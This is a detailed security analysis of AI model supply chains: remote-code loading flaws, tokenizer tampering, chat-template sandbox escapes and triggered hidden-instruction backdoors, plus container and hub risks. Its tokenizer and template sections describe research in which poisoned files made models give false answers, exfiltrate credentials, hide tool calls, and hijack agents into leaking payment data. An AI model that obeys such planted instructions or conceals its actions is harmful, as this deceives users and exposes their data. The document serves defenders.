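A malicious publisher can write harmful Python directly, without relying on any of these weaknesses. The alerts matter mainly for honest repositories that someone else could exploit. For example, if a modelling file downloads the latest version of another repository, that repository's owner can change what runs, even for a user who has read the modelling file and pinned its version.

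YARA produced no clear evidence of malware. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for the signature of a file format for 3D drawings. Most of the other common matches were for text that can indicate a check for virtual machines, which some malware performs to avoid analysis. Siddiq and colleagues correctly treat these matches as weak indicators in their results section, but call them malicious code in their conclusion. They also tried four scanners that Hugging Face uses or that serve a similar purpose, and these found nothing in the reachable code. This is only mild reassurance, because those scanners mostly inspect serialised models, and an attacker can write Python that matches no known signature.

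### What developers understand about the flag

The study also analysed 612 online discussions of the trust settings, including 297 proposed code changes and 222 issue reports on GitHub. Two of the researchers chose the relevant discussions, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect), and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

Many developers treated the flag as a compatibility problem. Their models failed to load because a wrapper did not pass the flag on, or because a hosting service did not allow custom code. Some wanted the maintainers of transformers to add the model's code to the library. Others edited the files themselves, sometimes because a benchmark's rules prohibited the flag. Some wrongly believed that the flag only allowed metadata to be loaded, or that choosing a particular version turned it on.

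The researchers searched for the names of the settings and kept GitHub issues only if the name was in the title, so people who had trouble are overrepresented and the study can't show how common these misunderstandings are. But they are easy to acquire, because the error message for a blocked load ends with the name of the setting that will make it work.

### Compiled kernels

A kernel here is a small compiled program that quickly performs one operation, such as a language model's attention step, on a graphics processor. The transformers library has been able to fetch kernels from Hugging Face since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025. Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* describes the function `get_kernel`, which downloads a package that suits the user's hardware and software, imports it, and returns a Python module.

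In this classification, a kernel is a plugin to the loader. The model's weights don't depend on it, and the `transformers` library can usually do the same arithmetic with its own code, only more slowly. The kernel replaces part of the loading program and runs with all of that program's privileges. It is harder to inspect than a `modeling_*.py` file because its main part is machine code. Hugging Face's build system is designed to let others recompile a kernel and compare the result with the published one.

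Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (July 2026) describes further protections. Kernels now have their own type of repository, and people must apply for permission to publish them. By default, the `kernels` package loads kernels only from publishers on a trusted list. To load any other kernel, a user must set `trust_remote_code=True`.

The list of trusted publishers does not protect users if someone steals a listed publisher's account. A user who asks for version 1 of a kernel gets the newest build on that version's branch, according to Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, so a hostile build could reach them without their changing anything. Signatures would help, since the thief would also need to sign the build. In July, publishers could sign kernels, but the `kernels` package did not yet check signatures when loading them. Until it does, users can run the separate verification command or request an exact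 revision.

### CVE-2026-4372

A flaw let a repository's `config.json` make transformers import an untrusted kernel even with `trust_remote_code` off. In *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traces it to three design faults.

The first was that transformers copied every field in `config.json` onto its configuration object, including fields that only the library was meant to set. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, determines which attention implementation the model uses.

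Second, the developers had protected this choice incompletely. When reading a file, the library replaced the public field, `attn_implementation`, with the user's setting, but it removed the internal field only when writing a file. An attacker's value for the internal field therefore survived reading.

The third fault was in the kernel loader, which treated any value of the form `account/repository` as a kernel on the hub. It downloaded and imported that kernel without checking the trust flag.

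An ordinary setting therefore acted as a reference to code. This changed the repository's class from "parse" to "import", even though the repository contained no Python and the user had refused custom code. Someone who checked only `auto_map` would have missed the reference.

The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed it by ignoring the internal attention field and a similar one when reading a file. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, because developers may not anticipate every dangerous field. Version 5.3.0 also requires the trust flag for kernels from outside Hugging Face's own `kernels-community` account. This second change is more valuable because it applies however the kernel's name gets into the program.

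The release notes mentioned the fix in one line about kernels, and the public vulnerability record did not appear until 24 May. Affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads almost three months after the fix.

Pluto Security also reports that people downloaded affected versions about 232 million times during the six months before the fix. Automated build systems often download the same package again for every run, so this figure is not a count of machines. A machine was vulnerable only if it also had the `kernels` package, which was downloaded about 1.7 million times in the same period. The attack also required the user to load a malicious repository. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but describes no case of anyone using it.

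The company argues that the `kernels` requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because the package is common on GPU servers, which often hold valuable credentials. It may be right about the servers, but judging by its own download figures, the requirement appears to have left far fewer machines exposed.

### Other failures of the same boundary

Similar flaws came to light in two other libraries in 2026, and in other parts of transformers.

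| Flaw | Where the software checked for consent | How code got past the check | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372, transformers | When importing custom model classes | Through the kernel loader | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with `kernels` |
| CVE-2026-5241, transformers | In the outer of two nested loads | The inner load took its trust flag from `config.json` | 5.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-22807, vLLM | In the usual loading functions | vLLM called the import function directly | 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0 |
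| CVE-2026-44827, Diffusers | During the download | Only the later import step recognised the file as code | Before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers | On the first of two requests to the hub | The repository changed before the second | Before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513, Diffusers | On the main repository's file list | The code came from another repository or a local folder | Before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047, transformers | After downloading the code | The file reached the disk, but could not run without consent | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 |

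CVE-2026-5241 concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images and loads a second model inside itself. LightGlue's configuration class read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded settings and used it when loading the second model (OSV, *CVE-2026-5241*, 2026). The publisher could therefore consent to running custom code on the user's behalf. Because the class was part of transformers, the flaw could affect even users who were deliberately avoiding custom code.

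vLLM is a program for serving language models to many users. It looked up `auto_map` itself and passed the result to the function in transformers that imports custom code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), this happened even with the trust flag set to `False`. The function did not check the flag because the code that normally calls it has already done so.

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how Diffusers loaded these models. A download function fetched the repository and checked it for custom code, then a second function read the settings again and imported any code it found. In CVE-2026-44827, the second function converted Python's empty value, `None`, to text and looked for a file with that name, a case the check did not cover.

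Exploiting CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. The library fetched the settings first and the other files in a separate request. Unless the user specified a version, each request fetched the newest one, so the files could change between requests. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap between the requests was about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could not realistically target one person, but repeated changes to a popular repository might affect some of the people downloading it.

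CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants that the GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, the model came from one repository and its pipeline code from another, and Diffusers checked only the first for code. In the other two, the model was in a local folder, so the download function, which contained the check, never ran. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to where Diffusers imports code, which closes all of these routes.

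Transformers relied on a similar assumption about local folders. A repository can include its own procedure for generating text, in a file called `custom_generate/generate.py`. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records that, until a change in June 2026, the library ran this file from a local folder without requiring the user's approval, even though such a folder is often a repository the user downloaded earlier.

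CERT/CC's note VU#456290 (CVE-2026-80047) covers the same feature. Transformers downloaded `generate.py` into its module cache before checking for consent. If the user refused, the file stayed there but did not run. In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary load was enough to write the file. From 5.0.0, the file was written only if the user explicitly requested custom generation. Version 5.17.0 moved the consent check before the download. Readers who relied on the note's first edition, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), would have believed that releases after 5.8.1 were safe.

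The severity of this flaw is disputed. The public record gives it 7.8 out of 10, a score that assumes complete compromise of the machine, while Hugging Face rates it 4.3. CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might use the cached file by mistake. Hugging Face replies that this can't happen for repositories on the hub, because the cache path includes the version's hash, and it has invited the reporter to demonstrate otherwise. Hugging Face's position is more convincing, since nobody has shown a way to run the file without consent.

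In most of these cases the check worked, but the code was imported through another path that lacked it. Each new feature that can import code, such as kernels or custom generation, adds a path where developers have to remember to include the check. They would not have to remember if the check were inside the function that performs the import. That function also has to take the user's decision from the user's own call, or a flaw like LightGlue's could still defeat the check.

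Zaban and Shani found that some loading paths in transformers check one version of a repository but then fetch and import the newest version of its code. If the owner changes the code in between, a user who had already agreed to custom code would run the new file. Transformers prints a warning but does not stop.

### Whether to allow custom code

The main argument for custom code is that people can use a new architecture the day a research group publishes it, without waiting for a library's maintainers to review and release it. Many experimental models would never get that review, because too few people use them to justify the maintainers' time. If a hub banned custom code, these researchers would probably distribute it through GitHub instead, where users would run it with no trust flag.

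For models that many people use, a reviewed copy of the code in a library is the better option, and some developers in Siddiq and colleagues' sample asked for one. Review can miss flaws, as it did with LightGlue, but a flaw in a library at least gets a public record and a fixed version, while nobody issues advisories for most `modeling_*.py` files.

Until a library includes the model, users can pin the code. Hugging Face recommends passing the hash of a specific version along with the trust flag. This only helps if someone has read that version and checked it for code that the files fetch from elsewhere. If `auto_map` points to another repository, the user has to pin that one too, through the separate `code_revision` setting. Pinning would also have closed the timing gap in Diffusers, but not stopped CVE-2026-4372, where the first version of a repository could already be malicious.

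Isolation is the only one of these measures that still helps when the trust flag fails. Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container with no credentials or outbound network access. One process can download the repository, and another can load it offline. For CVE-2026-4372, an offline load would probably have failed with an error, because the loader had to fetch the attacker's kernel from a separate repository.

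This arrangement is easy to justify on a company's model server, where the setup work happens once. It is more of a burden for a researcher who tries several new models a week in a notebook that also needs access to private data. That researcher could reasonably compromise by keeping the flag off by default and opening unfamiliar models first on a separate machine or account. Isolation cannot protect the data that users give to the model, because the custom code has to process it. Someone should therefore read a custom model's code before the model processes confidential records, even if the container is secure.

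## Tokenizers and chat templates

A user who refuses custom code and accepts only safetensors still depends on the publisher for the tokenizer and the chat template, which affect every conversation. An attacker who edits either one can change what the model reads or what the user sees without modifying the weights.

### What a tokenizer does and how it ships

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up each token's number in a vocabulary. It uses the vocabulary in reverse to turn the model's output numbers into text.

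Many tokenizers start from single characters and join them according to a ranked list of merges. If one merge joins `a` and `l` and another joins `al` and `l`, the word "all" becomes a single token. A rare word may stay in several pieces because the list lacks the merges to join them. Other rules handle details such as capital letters and spaces.

| Form | Contents | Action |
|---|---|---|
| `tokenizer.json` | Vocabulary, merges and rules, as JSON | Parse |
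| `tokenizer.model`, from Google's SentencePiece library | Word pieces with scores, in a binary layout | Parse |
| Metadata fields in a GGUF file | Vocabulary, merges and settings | Parse |
| `tokenization_*.py` | Python code for an unusual tokenizer | Import, if the trust flag permits it |
| A pickle | A saved Python object | Deserialise |

Pickled tokenizers are now rare. In older versions of the transformers library, the tokenizer for Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, could read its vocabulary from a pickle.

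Tokenizer parsers can have bugs too. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026), Hugging Face's tokenizers library reserved a buffer sized for the longest string in the vocabulary, then wrote each merge result into it. A longer result crashed the program as soon as it opened the file. A related arithmetic error in the same function might also corrupt memory.

### Changing text through the vocabulary

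In *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, NVIDIA's security testers edit one number in the vocabulary of BERT, an early language model from Google, using the sentence "deny all unauthorized users" as their example.

| | Original file | Edited file |
|---|---|---|
| Number for `deny` | 9772 | 3499 |
| Number for `allow` | 3499 | 3499 |
| What the model receives | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
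| How the model interprets it | deny all unauthorized users | allow all unauthorized users |

The numbers 101 and 102 mark the beginning and end of the text. The edited file is valid JSON, and loading it runs none of the attacker's code. The model processes the sentence incorrectly because its weights still associate 3499 with "allow".

NVIDIA points out that common loaders do not check whether each string has its own number. Such a check would catch this edit, but an attacker could get past the check by swapping the two numbers. The swap would also affect replies, so when the model generated "allow", the user would see "deny".

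Changing only the output can misdirect an AI agent. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a study for HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed single vocabulary strings in Microsoft's Phi-4. One edit sent every web address the model wrote through an attacker's server. Another turned a command for listing files into one that deleted a file. A third edit, to the bracket that closes a list of tool calls, added a call that could send the machine's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The same method works on the vocabulary inside a GGUF file.

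These edits have no trigger, so the altered string appears wherever the model uses that token. A user might soon notice strange web addresses or stray commands in ordinary replies. Divyanshu hid the extra tool call by having the attacker's server send back an instruction not to mention it, but this works only if the model complies.

Attackers can also limit the harm to certain inputs or models. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) replaced the whole tokenizer with one that mishandled only chosen words and phrases. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, an added token does nothing in the original model but becomes harmful when someone transfers the vocabulary to another model. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* describes altered tokenizers that raise costs. Such a change could be accidental or made by an attacker who wants to waste money.

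A tampered `tokenizer.json` still counts as an artifact that the loader parses in this classification. If a command runs, it is because an agent acts on the altered text. Such files are easy to check. Fine-tuning usually leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so a fine-tuned model's tokenizer should normally match the original model's, except for any tokens the fine-tuned model's publisher added. NVIDIA recommends checking the file when the program runs, because an attacker might alter a cached copy after an earlier check. It also recommends logging token activity, since text logs alone may not show what the model received.

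### How a chat template builds a prompt

A language model can only continue a single text, so the chat template builds one from a list of messages, each with a role such as `system`, `user` or `assistant`. A GGUF file stores the template in the metadata field `tokenizer.chat_template`.

A simple template might loop over the messages and, for each one, write an opening marker, the role, its text and a closing marker. OpenAI's ChatML format, described in *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has this layout. Suppose a user has asked for the capital of Australia, received the answer "Canberra", and now asks about New Zealand. The program passes all three messages to the template, which builds the prompt as follows.

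| Step | Text that the template adds |
|---|---|
| First pass of the loop | Opening marker, `user`, line break, `What is the capital of Australia?`, closing marker |
| Second pass | Opening marker, `assistant`, line break, `Canberra.`, closing marker |
| Third pass | Opening marker, `user`, line break, `And of New Zealand?`, closing marker |
| After the loop | Opening marker, `assistant`, line break |

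The model continues from the end of this text, so the last step makes it write the assistant's next reply. When the user asks another question, the program renders the template again with a longer list of messages. Real templates may be hundreds of lines long because they also handle tools, images and reasoning modes.

### Templates that escape to the host

Jinja templates can read the attributes of objects passed to them by the program that renders them. In Python, some of those attributes lead to an object's class and then to other parts of the running program, including functions that execute commands. A stranger's template can therefore run code on the machine if the program uses Jinja's ordinary renderer.

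Jinja also has a sandboxed renderer that blocks internal attributes and functions marked as unsafe but still allows loops, conditions and text operations. The transformers library uses a stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which also prevents templates from changing the program's lists and dictionaries. Jinja 3.1.6 fixed a vulnerability in the sandbox, so programs that rely on it need a current release.

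In May 2024, Patrick Peng reported that llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, rendered chat templates without a sandbox. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the package read the template from the GGUF file and rendered it with the ordinary renderer whenever it built a prompt. A malicious file could therefore load normally and run its code when the first conversation began. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2024-34359*, lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

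About a month earlier, a similar flaw had become public in LiteLLM, which gives applications a common interface to many models. NVD's *CVE-2024-2952 Detail* describes how LiteLLM rendered templates from `tokenizer_config.json` without proper precautions. This kind of attack works regardless of the format of the weights.

Programs written in C++ are less exposed to malicious chat templates. Düzgün explains that they render templates in a restricted engine without Python, so an attacker can't use the usual route through Python objects. The llama-cpp-python package ran the model in C++ but rendered its template in Python, so it lacked this protection. A C++ engine can still have memory bugs.

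In April 2026, almost two years after Peng's report, the same mistake turned up in the reranking feature of SGLang, a program for serving models. Reranking sorts documents by their relevance to a query. Once someone had loaded a malicious GGUF file, any reranking request could execute the attacker's code. CERT/CC recommended the stricter sandbox but received no reply from the maintainers. Its note, last revised on 27 April, lists no patch. The maintainers merged a fix two days later, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives 0.5.11 as the first safe version.

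The Hacker News (2026) groups the SGLang and llama-cpp-python flaws with CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM, but the vLLM flaw involved a different attacker and a milder effect. vLLM's server let clients send their own templates, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* explains that a crafted template could loop or recurse until the server stopped responding. The developers fixed this in version 0.11.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013*. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes a second vLLM flaw, in which a client could tie up the server through the template settings it sent. A sandbox limits what a template can reach but not how long it runs, so a server that accepts templates from clients also needs limits on time and memory.

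### Templates that add hidden instructions

A template can harm users without escaping from its engine, because its normal function is to write the model's prompt. The company Pillar Security demonstrated this in July 2025 with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a modified template that made the model insert a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. The model still responded normally to requests for jokes or general information.

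Pillar Security also found that the template a user checks on Hugging Face may not be the one they download. A GGUF repository often contains several versions of a model, compressed to different sizes, and each file has its own template. Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's template, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the version most people download. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a desktop program that loads the templates automatically, replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

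Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the method on a larger scale. Let *T*(*m*) be the prompt that the original template produces from a conversation *m*. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase *τ* and an instruction *π*, and the poisoned template *T*′ produces:

- *T*′(*m*) = *π* + *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *τ*
- *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

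In the New Zealand example, a change of fewer than ten lines would make the template add a system message at the start of the prompt if the user's second question contained a trigger phrase. Developers train models to prioritise system messages, and the user would still see only the three original messages. Without the trigger, the prompt is identical to the one from the clean template, so tests of the model's behaviour can reveal the change only if they include the phrase.

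The researchers used 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the poisoned template, and with and without the trigger. In one test, the phrase "please answer precisely" activated an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, "include references if relevant" made the model add an attacker's web address visibly, in a hidden comment or in encoded form.

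| Result with the poisoned template | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | About 90% | 14.8% |
| Replies with a visible attacker's address | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for the largest Llama model, but only from 90.0% to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers once triggered. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they do not claim to show a causal link. Larger models may also be better at avoiding the right answer because they can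 identify it more often.

The tests gave similar results when repeated with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. This is expected, since all four engines render the template before running the model.

### Effects on agents

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two sets of tasks that measure whether attackers can redirect agents. The trigger was "please complete this task carefully". The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

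| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

The paper's conclusion that poisoned templates "reliably hijack tool use" fits Mistral-8B much better than Qwen3-8B. The researchers don't regard Qwen's lower hijacking rates as a sign of safety, because on AgentDojo it rarely refused the hidden instruction but often focused on the user's task or reached its output limit while reasoning. That interpretation is fair, though an attacker relying on Qwen would still fail most of the time.

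Existing defences against injected instructions did little, because they mostly target text from outside sources, such as emails and web pages. One defence, which adds a warning to the prompt, cut Mistral-8B's attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers also poisoned models for two widely used agents. With browser-use, which operates a web browser, the trigger was the labels of the card fields on a checkout page, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent made-up payment details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. The phrase "make it production ready" led OpenHands, a programming agent, to add an attacker's script to the web application it was building.

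### What scanners reported

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face. They report that one, based on Phi-4, passed the hub's security scans without a warning. The scans looked for known malware, unsafe deserialisation and dangerous features of model formats, none of which the file contained.

Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face did not detect their malicious templates, and that a language model used to judge the templates caught only a small fraction. Their attack works slightly differently because the template always adds the same instruction, such as to assign a certain label to any sentence containing a certain word. The condition is therefore in the prompt rather than in the template's logic, and anyone who read the complete prompt would see it, even if the input didn't contain the trigger word.

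Both studies used the researchers' own test models, but in November 2026 Düzgün reported that attackers had used hidden template instructions in the Mir2k and timdedid models on Hugging Face.

### How to classify a poisoned template

A poisoned template and a clean one both belong to the class "render". The poisoned one uses Jinja's loops and conditions as designed, so the sandbox doesn't block it. This partly supports Hugging Face and LM Studio, whose software worked as its developers intended. A dishonest publisher could also get a similar effect by retraining the weights, but that requires data and computing power. Editing a template requires only a text editor, and it leaves the weights identical to the original developer's, so comparing the weights alone won't reveal the change.

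Publishers can also have good reasons to add text that users do not see. Fogel and colleagues wrote a protective template that labels users' messages as untrusted and removes any role markers from them. Across seven models, the average refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 61% to 69%, and to 73% when they combined the template with a system prompt about safety. This template works much like a poisoned one. The difference is whether the person running the model wants the added instructions, which cannot be determined by analyzing the template's code.

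The consequences depend on what reads the rendered text. The label "followed as an instruction", used here for a readme that an AI agent obeys, also fits a template's output. A template is in a stronger position than a readme because it can write system messages. It can mislead the user of a chat program, and it may let its author run commands indirectly through an agent that has a command line.

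### Checking or replacing the template

The most complete protection is to replace the publisher's template with one's own. llama.cpp's server, for example, accepts a separate template file when it starts. Replacing the template protects against both escapes and hidden instructions, provided that every feature of the program uses the new one. This condition is worth checking, since SGLang's reranking feature had its own rendering code. The new template must also match the format the model learned in training, or the model's answers may get worse. The original developer's repository is usually the best place to get one.

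People who want to keep the bundled template can compare it with the original developer's. They should extract it from the exact GGUF file they will run, because of the gap Pillar Security found on Hugging Face's page. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and shows any lines that differ. They consider the comparison impractical at scale, because many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons. This is a serious problem for a hub that wants to block files automatically, but much less so for a company with a few models, where someone can read the changed lines.

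Once someone has approved a template, the program can store its hash, a short fingerprint that changes with any edit, and refuse to load a template whose hash differs. This protects against a publisher who poisons the template after the review. A hub could similarly check templates against a list of approved hashes. In April 2026, the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to read. Fogel (2026) also proposed adding templates to CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components, so that publishers could sign them.

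Software can also show or log the complete prompt after rendering. A filter should check this rendered prompt, because one that checks only the user's message misses whatever the template adds. A conditional template adds its hidden instruction only to conversations that contain the trigger, so inspecting a few test prompts will probably miss it. Logging real prompts is more likely to catch it, but the logs will contain everything users wrote and will need protection.

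## Container images, build scripts and the hub's own workers

Someone who has checked a model's weights, code and chat template still needs a program to load them. Some publishers supply that program as a container image or as a Dockerfile, the instructions for building one. For demos, the hub usually builds and runs the image. Hubs also open strangers' files for other purposes, such as previewing a dataset. A malicious file can do more damage on a hub's machine than on a laptop, because the hub holds other people's models and credentials.

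### When a container artifact executes

Code runs when someone builds a container image, and again when someone starts a container from it. Storing or copying the image does not run anything in it. Krispin (2026), in *How to Push a Docker Image to Docker Hub*, explains that publishing an image does not start the application inside.

Suppose a publisher wants to host a demo of an image classifier. The repository contains a program (`app.py`), a list of Python packages (`requirements.txt`), and a Dockerfile with the five lines below.

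| Line | What happens | Third-party code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| `FROM python:3.12-slim` | The builder downloads a base image that contains Linux and Python | Usually none yet |
| `COPY . /app` | The builder copies the repository's files into the image | None |
| `RUN pip install -r /app/requirements.txt` | Python installs the packages during the build | Programs from the base image, and the build scripts of some packages |
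| `USER 1000` | The builder records that later commands should use an ordinary account | None |
| `CMD ["python", "/app/app.py"]` | The builder records this command, which runs when the container starts | `app.py`, the packages it imports, and whatever the model executes as it loads |

Most of the risk during the build comes from the `RUN` line. It runs before the `USER` line, so the packages install with administrator rights inside the container. Python's installer, pip, mostly just unpacks a wheel, which is already built, but it has to build a source distribution by running the package's own build script. It may run that script just to find out which other packages are needed.

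A publisher can tell pip to accept only wheels. This keeps the build scripts from running, but the package's code still runs when `app.py` imports it. The restriction is most useful when the build machine holds keys that the demo does not. JavaScript packages can have install scripts too. npm, the usual installer, has long run them automatically, while pnpm, an alternative, has blocked them by default since version 10.

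A reviewer who reads only the `RUN` lines in a Dockerfile would miss two other ways that code can run during a build. A base image can contain `ONBUILD` instructions, which store commands that execute whenever someone builds another image on top of it. A special comment at the top of a Dockerfile can also name an image that Docker's builder downloads and runs to interpret the rest of the file.

The same Dockerfile can produce a different image next month. The maintainers of `python:3.12-slim` regularly point that name at newer builds, and pip installs the newest release of any package without a fixed version. Anyone who requests a finished image by its digest, a hash of its contents, gets the same files. Even then, `app.py` may download the latest version of a model each time it starts.

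### Packages that carry only weights

A container registry, a server that stores images, can also store models that are not runnable images, as Ollama's library does. Its packages have the same outer structure as a container image, with a manifest, a short JSON file that lists the parts and their digests. The parts are typically a GGUF file, a chat template, default settings and a licence. The package has no Linux file system and no command to start. Publishers describe it in a Modelfile, which begins with `FROM` like a Dockerfile but has no equivalent of `RUN`.

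The commands for using the two kinds of package also look alike. `docker run` starts a program from the image, whereas `ollama run` uses Ollama's own program to parse the weights and render the template. A container image therefore belongs to the class "run" and an Ollama package to "parse, render". Ollama's templates normally use Go's template language, which gives no access to Python objects, but a publisher can still use a template to add hidden instructions to a prompt.

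Docker also distributes weights-only packages, for a feature called Model Runner. The manifest labels each part with a media type, so a user can usually tell these packages from container images before downloading anything large. Something called a "model package" may contain more than weights, however. KitOps, another packaging tool, can include source code and notebooks, and those may run once someone unpacks them.

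A program that downloads weights-only packages can itself have security flaws. Before version 0.1.34, released in 2024, Ollama built file names from the digests in a manifest without checking the format of the digests. A malicious registry could therefore make Ollama write files elsewhere on the machine, which could lead to code execution (CVE-2024-37032).

*Hugging Face brings chunk deduplication to AI containers* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Hugging Face now offers a container registry alongside its weights and datasets. The registry uses the same permissions and access tokens as the model repositories. O'Shei welcomes this because teams no longer have to maintain a second set of accounts. But a thief with one broadly scoped token might be able to replace both a company's model and the program that serves it.

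### What a container isolates

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the Linux kernel restricts. The kernel gives them a separate view of the file system, the network and other processes, and can limit their memory and processor time. In a normal configuration, a program inside a container cannot read the host's files or interfere with other containers.

These restrictions depend on the kernel, which all containers on a machine share, and on the privileged host programs that set each container up. A flaw in either can let a program escape its container. Isolation also doesn't protect what the operator puts inside the container, such as an access token in an environment variable, or services that the container can reach over the network.

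Containers that use a GPU need driver files and devices from the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides these, running with administrator rights on the host while it handles an image that a stranger may have made. Security researchers found three serious vulnerabilities in the toolkit in less than a year, each of which could let code escape from a container.

| Flaw | Made public | Mistake in the toolkit | What a crafted image could gain | Fixed in |
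|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | A gap between checking a file path and using it | Access to the host's file system | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The same kind of gap, which the first fix had not fully closed | Access to the host's file system | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A privileged set-up program accepted environment variables from the image | Code execution with administrator rights on the host | 1.17.8 |

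In each case, the attacker needed someone to start the crafted image on a machine with a vulnerable toolkit. That is hard to arrange at a company that runs only its own images, but services that rent out shared GPUs routinely let customers start their own images, so an attacker can do this as a customer.

The three flaws are good evidence against relying on containers alone to separate customers on GPU machines. They are weaker evidence about containers without GPU access, which don't use the toolkit. A hub can add a stronger boundary by giving each customer a virtual machine with its own kernel, so that an escape from the container reaches only that customer's virtual machine. Separate virtual machines make it harder to share an expensive processor between small jobs.

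### The hub as a consumer

Much of a hub's computing consists of opening files that strangers have uploaded.

| Service | What it opens | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset preview | Data files and the settings that describe them | Parse, sometimes render |
| Format converter | Weights, often as a pickle | Deserialise |
| Hosted inference | A whole model repository | Whatever the load call does |
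| Demo hosting | A Dockerfile or application | Build, run |

In April 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz published two attacks on these services. The first used the Inference API, which lets people try hub models without setting up their own hardware. Wiz uploaded a modified model as a private repository and sent it a request, which opened a reverse shell on the machine that loaded it. Wiz then obtained credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives programs temporary credentials for the machine they run on. Using these credentials and common misconfigurations in the cluster, Wiz reached other customers' models, datasets and Spaces.

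Wiz introduced the research by saying that "AI models in practice are actually code". That was true of Wiz's own model, which exploited deserialisation, but the same attack would not have worked with a safetensors file that uses a built-in architecture. An inference service that accepts only such files would avoid this attack but would also reject many older models.

The second attack started with a malicious Dockerfile in a Space. The build service is meant to run strangers' Dockerfiles, so that step alone was not a flaw. The danger was that the build could reach container registries, which an attacker could have tampered with, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*. Altered images in those registries could have spread the attack to other customers. Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems.

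HiddenLayer's takeover of the safetensors conversion Space, in the same year, put users' access tokens at risk as well as the bot's. HiddenLayer notes that converting a public repository did not require a token from its owner. To convert a private one, users had to enter their own token, which an attacker who controlled the Space could have collected. *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, HiddenLayer's report, describes such users as "liable to have had their token stolen", though the research showed only that theft was possible.

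PyTorch's restricted loader, now the default, has since made this attack harder, but a flaw in that loader would still expose any token in the same container.

### Dataset scripts and their removal

Datasets could once include their own code too, in a Python file with the same name as the repository. For example, CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text used to train programs to find names, had `conll2003.py`. The datasets library imported the script, which typically downloaded the original files, parsed them and returned the examples one by one. This let people publish data in almost any format, but anyone who loaded such a dataset ran its publisher's code.

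The hub's dataset viewer had the same problem on its own machines. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the viewer's maintainers wrote that they had disabled it for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". They advised publishers to switch to a standard format such as CSV or Parquet.

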